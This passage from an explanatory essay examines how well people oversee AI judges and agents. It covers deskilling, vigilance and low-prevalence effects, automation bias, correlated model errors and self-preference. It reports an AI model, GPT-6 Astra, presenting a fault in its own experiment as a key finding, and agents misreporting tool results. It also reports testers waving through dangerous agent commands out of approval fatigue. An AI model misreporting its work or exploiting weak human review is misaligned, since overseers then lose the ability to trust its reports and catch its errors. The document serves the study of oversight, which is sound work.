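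A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often they found at least one polyp 5 millimeters or larger:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
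|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after using AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss is therefore possible, but a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely in this group.

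Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once people stop using AI, which would make it look more like a habit than a lost skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the average number of *advanced* adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so a study that counts only larger polyps could miss a decline in finding small ones.

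*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study is weak evidence that a few months of AI help destroys expert judgment. It better supports the possibility that people who use AI on some days work less carefully on the others. If a developer has reviewers check an AI judge's labels most of the week and label without help on Fridays, the Friday labels may therefore be worse than those from people who always work alone.

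### People who never learned

These doctors and pilots learned their skills before automation took over part of the job. A new researcher who has always used an AI judge may have no such skill to lose. A single test can't distinguish the two cases, because a low score could mean that someone has forgotten how to judge or that they never learned. Someone who has forgotten may need only a refresher, while someone who never learned needs full training, with examples and feedback.

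The clearest experiment on this comes from programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied professional software engineers who were learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards than those without one, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and didn't finish the task significantly faster.

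Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of engineers working with an AI assistant and found that those who stayed mentally engaged with the task still tended to learn well from it, while those who delegated the work learned less. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the more engaged ones may have been better or more motivated learners to begin with.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, people did worse without AI after having used it, especially if they had asked for solutions instead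 of hints.

How people use AI probably affects their skill at judging in much the same way. A new reviewer who reads the AI judge's verdict and then looks for reasons to agree is asking for a solution. A reviewer who labels first and then studies the cases where the judge disagreed has to think through each comparison, and may learn from the disagreements if somebody can say who was right.

A small amount of evidence suggests that AI can help medical trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. With so few doctors, individual talent could easily explain the difference. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on but showed no significant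 improvement afterwards. They had gained more than a year of experience by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm caused by the AI.

The concern that trainees will never learn to see an AI's mistakes also appears in fields with even less evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, raises it but reports no direct evidence of deskilling among them. Matt Beane, who studies technology at work, describes a less direct way AI could keep trainees from learning in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*. AI makes senior programmers more productive, but junior ones may lose the chance to learn by working with them. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a senior researcher who now settles difficult labels with a model instead of a junior colleague.

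### Which parts of judging could fade

To judge model outputs, a reviewer needs to know the subject, know how models tend to go wrong, and apply the criteria consistently. These abilities probably fade at different rates.

Subject knowledge may fade slowly, because people often use it outside labeling. A lawyer who stops labeling answers about unfair dismissal can keep up with the law by practicing it, though less well if the lawyer's office also hands its legal research to AI. Full-time researchers at an AI developer may have less chance to use their knowledge of medicine or law, and the results on mental tasks suggest that their accuracy could suffer. They can look up a forgotten fact only if they notice that an answer depends on it.

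Knowledge of how models fail can become outdated even if reviewers forget nothing. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of invented web addresses but only 30 percent of an agent's false reports about its own work. If invented addresses make up 80 percent of a model's errors and false reports make up the rest, the reviewer catches 78 percent of all errors. If the proportions are reversed in the next model, the same reviewer catches only 42 percent.

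The errors that judges need to catch are already changing. Mitchell and colleagues describe errors specific to agents, such as calling software tools that don't exist or misreporting what a real tool returned. They cite research by Yin and colleagues in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made such errors more common. Someone who learned to judge chat replies in 2022 would have had little reason to look for these errors.

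Outdated knowledge can also mislead reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A reviewer may have learned from early models that clumsy answers are often wrong, and may then trust a newer model's polished answers too much. Labeling more of the old comparisons would reinforce this habit, much as practicing familiar faults did not make pilots better at handling new ones. Reviewers have to study the outputs of current models to keep their knowledge up to date, whether or not they produce labels for training.

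A reviewer may also become less consistent after a long break, growing stricter or more lenient even if d' stays the same. Rereading the instructions and discussing some examples might be enough to correct this. But the standard itself may have changed during the break. A labeler who perfectly remembered Anthropic's early instructions might still reward evasive replies, which the company later decided it didn't want.

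Labelers may also have less skill to lose than pilots or doctors. Doctors can learn from lab results whether a growth was an adenoma, but labelers rarely find out whether their judgments were right. Even so, Google DeepMind's labelers may have improved with practice.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, reviewed the evidence from medicine and aviation and concluded that none of it isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to find errors unaided. They propose recording the checking people do over time and repeatedly testing how well they do it. A developer could randomly choose some labelers to continue and others to stop, then test both groups every few months on outputs from an old model and a new one. If those who stopped got worse on the old model's outputs, they would be losing skill, but if they fell behind only on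 the new model's, their knowledge would be out of date.

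## Can people catch rare errors in labels made by AI?

Even reviewers who have kept their skills can miss errors when almost all the labels they check are correct. If an AI judge is right 98 times in 100, a person auditing its labels will usually agree with it. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. People miss things because they have been watching for too long, because what they are looking for is rare, or because they trust a machine that is usually right. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

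### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes them as well trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more and more submarines as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem at the Royal Air Force's request.

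In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one equal step each second (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). They had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps.

Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. When people took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes, they recovered completely. Some people also had to listen for a telephone message. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when they heard the message, which was to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft, and Mackworth warned them to be on high alert while it crossed a danger zone, but the warning had no effect.

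In later experiments, this vigilance decrement was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, which would lower their d', or they may only become less willing to report a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, traces the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers found that people became more reluctant to report signals and another found that they became less sensitive to them.

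The pace of the task explains part of the disagreement. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman had people listen for rare targets among sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute. They became more reluctant to report a target in every version of the task, but their sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and they had to compare each one with a sound they remembered. But when See and colleagues later combined 138 experimental conditions, they found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority.

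Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that some of this loss came from how researchers calculated it. If people already flag almost no correct items, growing reluctance to flag lowers their hit rate, but their false-alarm rate can barely fall. The calculated d' then drops even though people can tell the items apart as well as before. To test this, Thomson's team asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and gave some of them a few lures, which were words for other creatures. When the team analyzed only the targets and the lures, people had become more reluctant to flag words but no worse at telling them apart. Critics replied that the team had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

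People may also stop paying attention for a while. Someone who daydreams for five minutes reports nothing, which looks in the results like a mixture of reluctance and lower sensitivity. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for all three changes. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found lapses of attention but no loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that some of the measured losses are artifacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

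Auditing preference labels is much slower than these tasks. A reviewer might read one comparison a minute, with both answers on the screen. In See and colleagues' analysis, tasks that used symbols and needed no comparison from memory showed almost no loss of sensitivity at the slowest pace. Reluctance and lapses are therefore more likely problems in an audit than loss of sensitivity, although reading two long answers is much harder than spotting a particular digit.

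### When wrong labels are rare

People miss rare things even when they aren't tired. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

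*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of displays, which is a plausible error rate for an AI judge. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target (g = −1.80) but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity (g = 0.13, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in reluctance, so the true increase may be smaller. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

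People who learned after every display whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report a target. When 98 labels in 100 are correct, reviewers who get this kind of feedback mostly learn that they were right to let a label pass. Mackworth, however, found that feedback reduced the decline in detection during a long watch. Both results could be true if feedback keeps people alert and also shows them how rare the targets are.

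Without feedback, a reviewer's standards can also shift. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time and began to include milder examples in a category as it became rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who looks for misleading answers and finds very few might begin to flag answers that are only a little vague.

The rarity of each kind of error matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Suppose an AI judge makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 labels, rewarding answers with dead links in 190 cases and answers with a dangerous dose of medicine in ten. A reviewer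 could become very good at finding the dead links and still miss most of the dangerous doses.

Mind wandering, more than reluctance to report a target, may explain why people miss rare ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the displays, whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could account for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If that is right, giving reviewers breaks will help more than telling them to flag anything doubtful. But this is one study, it relied on people's own reports, and its rare targets still appeared in 10 percent of displays.

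### Trusting a judge that is usually right

Unlike Mackworth's and Wolfe's volunteers, reviewers of AI labels often see a machine's answer. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. A related problem is complacency, which means checking a machine too rarely because it seems reliable. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

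*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency toward complacency, cites an experiment that varied how reliable the automation was. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often. But even when the automation was quite unreliable, they caught fewer errors than people who did the task by hand. An AI judge that improves from 90 to 98 percent accuracy makes fewer mistakes, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

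Bainbridge expected operators to monitor a system poorly once it had worked well for a long time. She noted that managers often make operators keep a log to try to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can tick "label checked" without noticing what the label says.

### One audit, worked through

The following numbers are an illustration, not results from a study. An AI judge has made 10,000 labels and 200 of them are wrong. An alert reviewer has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so the reviewer finds 180 wrong labels and also flags 490 of the 9,800 right ones. The table compares this person with three others who find fewer errors:

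| Reviewer | Wrong labels found | Right labels flagged | Calculated d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 490 | 2.93 |
| Reluctant to flag because errors are rare | 140 | about 80 | 2.93 |
| Less able to tell right from wrong | about 128 | 490 | 2.0 |
| Alert, but passes a quarter of the labels unread | 135 | about 370 | 2.23 |

The last three reviewers find similar numbers of wrong labels, so a developer who counted only the errors caught would not know which problem it had. False alarms clearly distinguish the reluctant reviewer. They are less helpful for identifying the reviewer who skips labels, whose calculated d' has fallen even though they judge the labels they read as well as ever.

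If the developer tells the reluctant reviewer to flag anything doubtful, this person can again find 180 wrong labels, but with about 410 more false alarms. The same instruction would work badly for the reviewer whose d' has fallen to 2.0, who would have to flag about 2,300 correct labels to find 180 wrong ones. More time, evidence such as quotations from sources, or further training would help that reviewer more. The reviewer who skips labels needs shorter sessions or a break.

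The reluctant reviewer isn't necessarily being careless. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best point at which to report a signal. Applied to labels, it is:

best threshold = (right labels ÷ wrong labels) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer flags a label. At a threshold of 10, the reviewer flags a label only if it looks at least ten times more typical of wrong labels than of right ones. Here there are 49 right labels for every wrong one, so the best threshold is 49 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and a hit and a correct pass are equally good. The reluctant reviewer's threshold is about 16, and the alert reviewer's is about 1.7.

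By this standard, even the reluctant reviewer flags too readily. The alert reviewer makes 510 mistakes, counting misses and false alarms, while the reluctant one makes 140. The alert reviewer's threshold is best only if catching a wrong label matters about 29 times as much as accepting a correct one. A developer that wants people to flag as readily as the alert reviewer has to tell them that misses are much worse than false alarms, and must not mark them down for false alarms.

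### What an audit can do differently

Someone who favors label audits can fairly object that reviewers work under different conditions from radar operators. Labels stay on the screen, and reviewers can work at their own pace, read a sample instead of everything, stop after half an hour, and make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer.

Short sessions should help with the vigilance decrement. At one minute each, a random sample of 1,000 labels takes about 17 hours, which a few people could split into 33 half-hour sessions over a week. Even very short pauses may help. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But errors will still be rare in short sessions. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, more than half of the 30-label sessions will contain no errors.

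Letting people work at their own pace offers limited protection against missing rare errors. In Dewis and colleagues' experiment, each display stayed on the screen until the person responded, yet people were still more likely to miss a target when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits did not reliably change this effect. People with unlimited time may still stop looking early.

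Sampling saves work, but the developer then has to estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole set. The share of labels that a reviewer flags includes both hits and false alarms, so the estimate is:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The alert reviewer flags 6.7 percent of labels, so the formula gives an error rate of (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2 percent, which is correct. The reluctant reviewer flags only 2.2 percent. If the developer assumes this person has the alert reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates, the formula gives an impossible error rate of −3.3 percent. The developer has to know its reviewers' current hit and false-alarm rates. Even then, with a sample of 1,000, chance alone could move the estimate by a percentage point or more.

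Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's verdict changes their task the most. They choose answer A or B instead of looking for rare mistakes, and a program finds the comparisons where they and the AI disagree. If A and B are each better about half the time, neither choice is rare. Reviewers also can't follow the AI's verdict, because they haven't seen it.

This makes more work later. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80 percent of comparisons, whether or not the AI judge is right. In a sample of 1,000 labels with 20 wrong, the reviewer will disagree with 16 of the wrong labels and 196 of the right ones. Somebody then has to settle 212 disagreements to find 16 errors. That is manageable when there is a fact to look up, but much harder when the question is which answer is more helpful.

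### Planting known errors

A developer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by seeding the ordinary labels with known mistakes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system already used in airports, Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveler's bag. When the screener spots the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

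Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and 10 percent of the ordinary displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after they responded. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

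In the next experiment, people searched for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared among the planted targets. The more often they planted a letter, the more people improved at finding it. But when all the planted targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target planted most often, which may explain these results.

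So seeded dead links would probably help reviewers find dead links, but might not help them at all with kinds of error that haven't been seeded. A developer can seed new kinds of error as people discover them, but not kinds that nobody knows about, and a high score on seeded errors is little evidence that reviewers would notice those.

Planted targets haven't always worked well in other studies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cases among the scans didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each one. If a label audit is meant to catch more mistakes rather than measure how many reviewers miss, a second reviewer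 may therefore be a better use of money than a large number of seeded errors.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's apparent failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Gawron similarly compares false signals to crying wolf. Lost trust is a serious problem in a control room, where an operator who ignores a reliable system can cause an accident. It matters less in an audit, where the reviewer is supposed to doubt the judge, but a reviewer who comes to believe that the judge is worse than it is may flag too many good labels. The developer can reduce this risk by telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted and revealing each one after they respond, as airports do. To measure false alarms properly, the developer should also plant some correct labels that look wrong, like Thomson's lures. It has to remove every planted label before training on the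 data.

### People who approve an agent's commands

The largest recent experiment on missed AI errors comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests and warns that approving so many leads to approval fatigue, the problem that worried Mitchell and colleagues. By August, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

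Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than the same people as they tired.

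Anthropic now uses an AI classifier in place of most of these requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so in this experiment, adding a person who clicks through every request would have caught very few of the commands the classifier missed.

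Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also didn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers can't tell whether testers who approved dangerous ones failed to recognize the danger, were reluctant to refuse, or hadn't read the request.

Approving commands also differs from auditing labels in ways that probably make it harder to do well. A programmer wants to finish a piece of work, and each request interrupts it. Parasuraman and Manzey expected complacency when tasks compete like this. An auditor's only job is to check, and no other work is held up while they think. The auditor can also judge the two answers without seeing which one the AI chose, whereas a permission request reveals the AI's choice. But a dangerous command may be obvious to anyone who reads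 it, while a wrong label may take real expertise to recognize.

Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may have stronger opinions about them. Users may also pay more attention to a plan because it gives them one substantial decision to think about instead of dozens of small ones. A developer might want to present an audit the same way. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

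## What do human labels reveal that AI judges miss?

People who check an AI judge can make its labels more accurate only if their mistakes differ from the judge's. If a labeler and a judge both reward answers with invented web addresses, the labeler will approve the labels that need changing. A developer could have a second AI model check the first for much less money. Whether the developer should still pay people depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, and on whether people make different ones.

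### Models often make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking at each pair of models only on the questions both got wrong. Every question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the average pair matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random wrong choices.

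Models chose the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

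Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers count only the agreement that accuracy doesn't explain. The simplest version of the measure comes from earlier work on image recognition:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

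Two models "agree" here when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two AI judges are each right on 90 percent of comparisons. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent, so the expected agreement is 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same items.

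The full measure, CAPA by Goel and colleagues, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. A plain preference label has only one wrong answer, so the simple version is enough.

Similarity matters a great deal if the second judge is used to find the first one's errors. In 10,000 comparisons, the first judge in the example makes 1,000 mistakes. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the second judge disagrees with 900 of those mistakes. With a similarity of 0.5, it disagrees with only 450, and the other 550 wrongly seem to have passed an independent check.

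Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as judges.

Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and mostly multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions, which is closer to a judge's work. They measured how far each model's ratings were from human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human raters, though. If they were unusually strict about gaps in employment, every model would differ from them in the same direction.

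None of this proves that people and models make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other. That difference could shrink. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

Overlapping errors also limit what a model can learn from another model's labels. Goel and colleagues had small models, each already trained on the task, label data for larger ones. Training on these labels raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the small models' 79.2 percent. The gain was bigger on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy). For the same reason,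 human labels might be most useful in training where labelers know things the model doesn't, but this experiment used only labels from models.

### Judges that favor their own kind

AI judges also show self-preference, which means they rate their own outputs more highly than the quality deserves. A judge that favors its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better, so a fair test needs a separate measure of quality.

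*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. A judge with this bias could approve work that people would reject. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

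In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, staff recognized that an AI had presented a fault in its own experiment as a finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the pilot experiment, which GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The researchers don't report trying another AI as a judge, and one might have recognized the fault too, but a judge that read only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect anything.

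The usual remedy for self-preference is to have a different model judge. Goel and colleagues tested how well this works with nine judges and 39 models. Each judge marked the models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's actual accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

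AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from another company. But on the multiple-choice version, the small model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. Across all nine judges, the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84, partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The study couldn't show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

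This can happen without favoritism. If a judge would get a question wrong itself, it will accept the same wrong answer from another model and reject the right one. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards, where judges gave weaker models too much credit and stronger ones too little.

Scoring models against an AI judge's answers instead of human labels can rank them in exactly the reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the others right and B gets 10. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong. B matches on the 80 and on only 10 others, so it scores 90, even though it is the better model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this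 reversal always happens on two-option questions if the models are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet that condition, but in the paper's experiment with Llama 3 70B as the judge, the ranking of a leaderboard's top ten models still came out badly scrambled, though the judge was right on 79 percent of the questions.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee new models with older, trusted ones. The models that most need checking are often better than the judge, and the judge marks them down for correct answers.

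### Where AI judges do as well as people

People make poor judges too, and for some work an AI judge is at least as good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study, had models compare two answers to open-ended questions. According to Dorner and colleagues, the AI judge agreed with experts 85 percent of the time. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and the two researchers who labeled helpfulness by hand for Banerjee and colleagues agreed 80 percent. These people judged different comparisons from those in the 2023 study, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But if an AI judge agrees with an expert as often as a second expert would, paying the second expert may add very little.

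In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, people were less accurate than the AI on the sentences where the AI had high confidence. Models are also catching up on some kinds of expert judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. They designed a series of experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best expert attempt with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate is imprecise, as the saving in computing could be as small as 1.15-fold or as large as 4.4-fold. The test also has only eight tasks, and it measured how well participants did research, not how well they graded it. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that only people have judgment about experiments.

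Good presentation can also mislead human raters, as dead links did with Anthropic's early labelers. In the Google comparison of human and AI labels, adjusting for length removed more than half of the AI-trained model's lead over its starting point in summaries, although longer summaries may also have contained more of what readers wanted. Goel and colleagues note that human annotators sometimes share two well-known faults of AI judges, a preference for long answers and a preference for answers in a certain position. Labelers who share these faults can't correct them in AI judges. A confident tone can also mislead people, as in the DeepMind experiment, where those who saw the AI's full reasoning did worse than chance when the AI was wrong.

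On less settled questions, AI judges still trail the experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs on which researchers felt strongly. The paper estimates that human researchers agree with the test's labels 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

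With 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by about 10 points either way, but it would still be below the researchers' score. Self-preference probably doesn't explain the gap, because one model wrote all the proposals. However, if Fable 5 identified a flaw that all the researchers had missed, its answer would count as wrong. Baig and colleagues also removed the pairs on which researchers were unsure, and a model might have looked better on those, or at least no worse than the people.

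*EuroExec* (2026), which compares models with experts on decisions that European executives face, strongly favors human evaluation for open-ended work. The one AI judge it tested showed biases that earlier studies had described. But the paper acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models would mean repeating the whole study once the original experts were no longer available. With an AI judge whose version and instructions stay fixed, a developer can compare this year's model with last year's by the same standard, even if that standard is biased.

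Together, these results favor paying people where they can find out something the judge doesn't know. Labelers can get information that isn't in the answer by clicking on its links or running its code. If they only read two fluent answers on an unfamiliar subject and pick the more convincing one, they are using much the same evidence as the AI judge, and probably less well.

### How grading changes the criteria

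People often don't know in advance what a good answer is, although the argument so far has assumed that somebody does and that the question is who applies the standard more accurately. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professional developers use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. In this study, the outputs were names of people, companies and other things that a model had picked out from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria for judging the outputs and let the developers edit those criteria. It then wrote several possible checks for each criterion, some in ordinary code and some as instructions to an AI judge. Meanwhile, the developers marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks.

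Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add new ones when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the ones they had. Two of them began with a rule that everything the model picked out had to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if *most* of the items were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

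All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant's criterion meant that the model should leave Nike out altogether, while another's meant that it should list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant. The first worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs. An AI judge given the same sentence as a written principle would have applied one reading to every output, and its verdicts might have looked perfectly consistent.

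The employment lawyer whose rubric had no deduction for invented court cases is in a similar position. Reading 20 answers would probably fix the rubric. That number comes from a participant in Shankar and colleagues' study, who said the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. People who write principles for an AI judge without grading anything can still state broad values well, but they will tend to miss failures they have never seen and ambiguities that only appear in real cases.

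Changing the criteria isn't always an improvement. Moving from "all" to "most" proper nouns may mean that the first rule was too strict, or that two people had got used to a model's mistakes. Shankar and colleagues describe the developers as fitting their criteria to the model's behavior, which would be worrying in someone who oversees the model. One participant sometimes marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, so grading can also lock in a standard that the grader no longer believes in. A sensible precaution is to have a second person who hasn't seen the outputs approve any change that makes a criterion more lenient.

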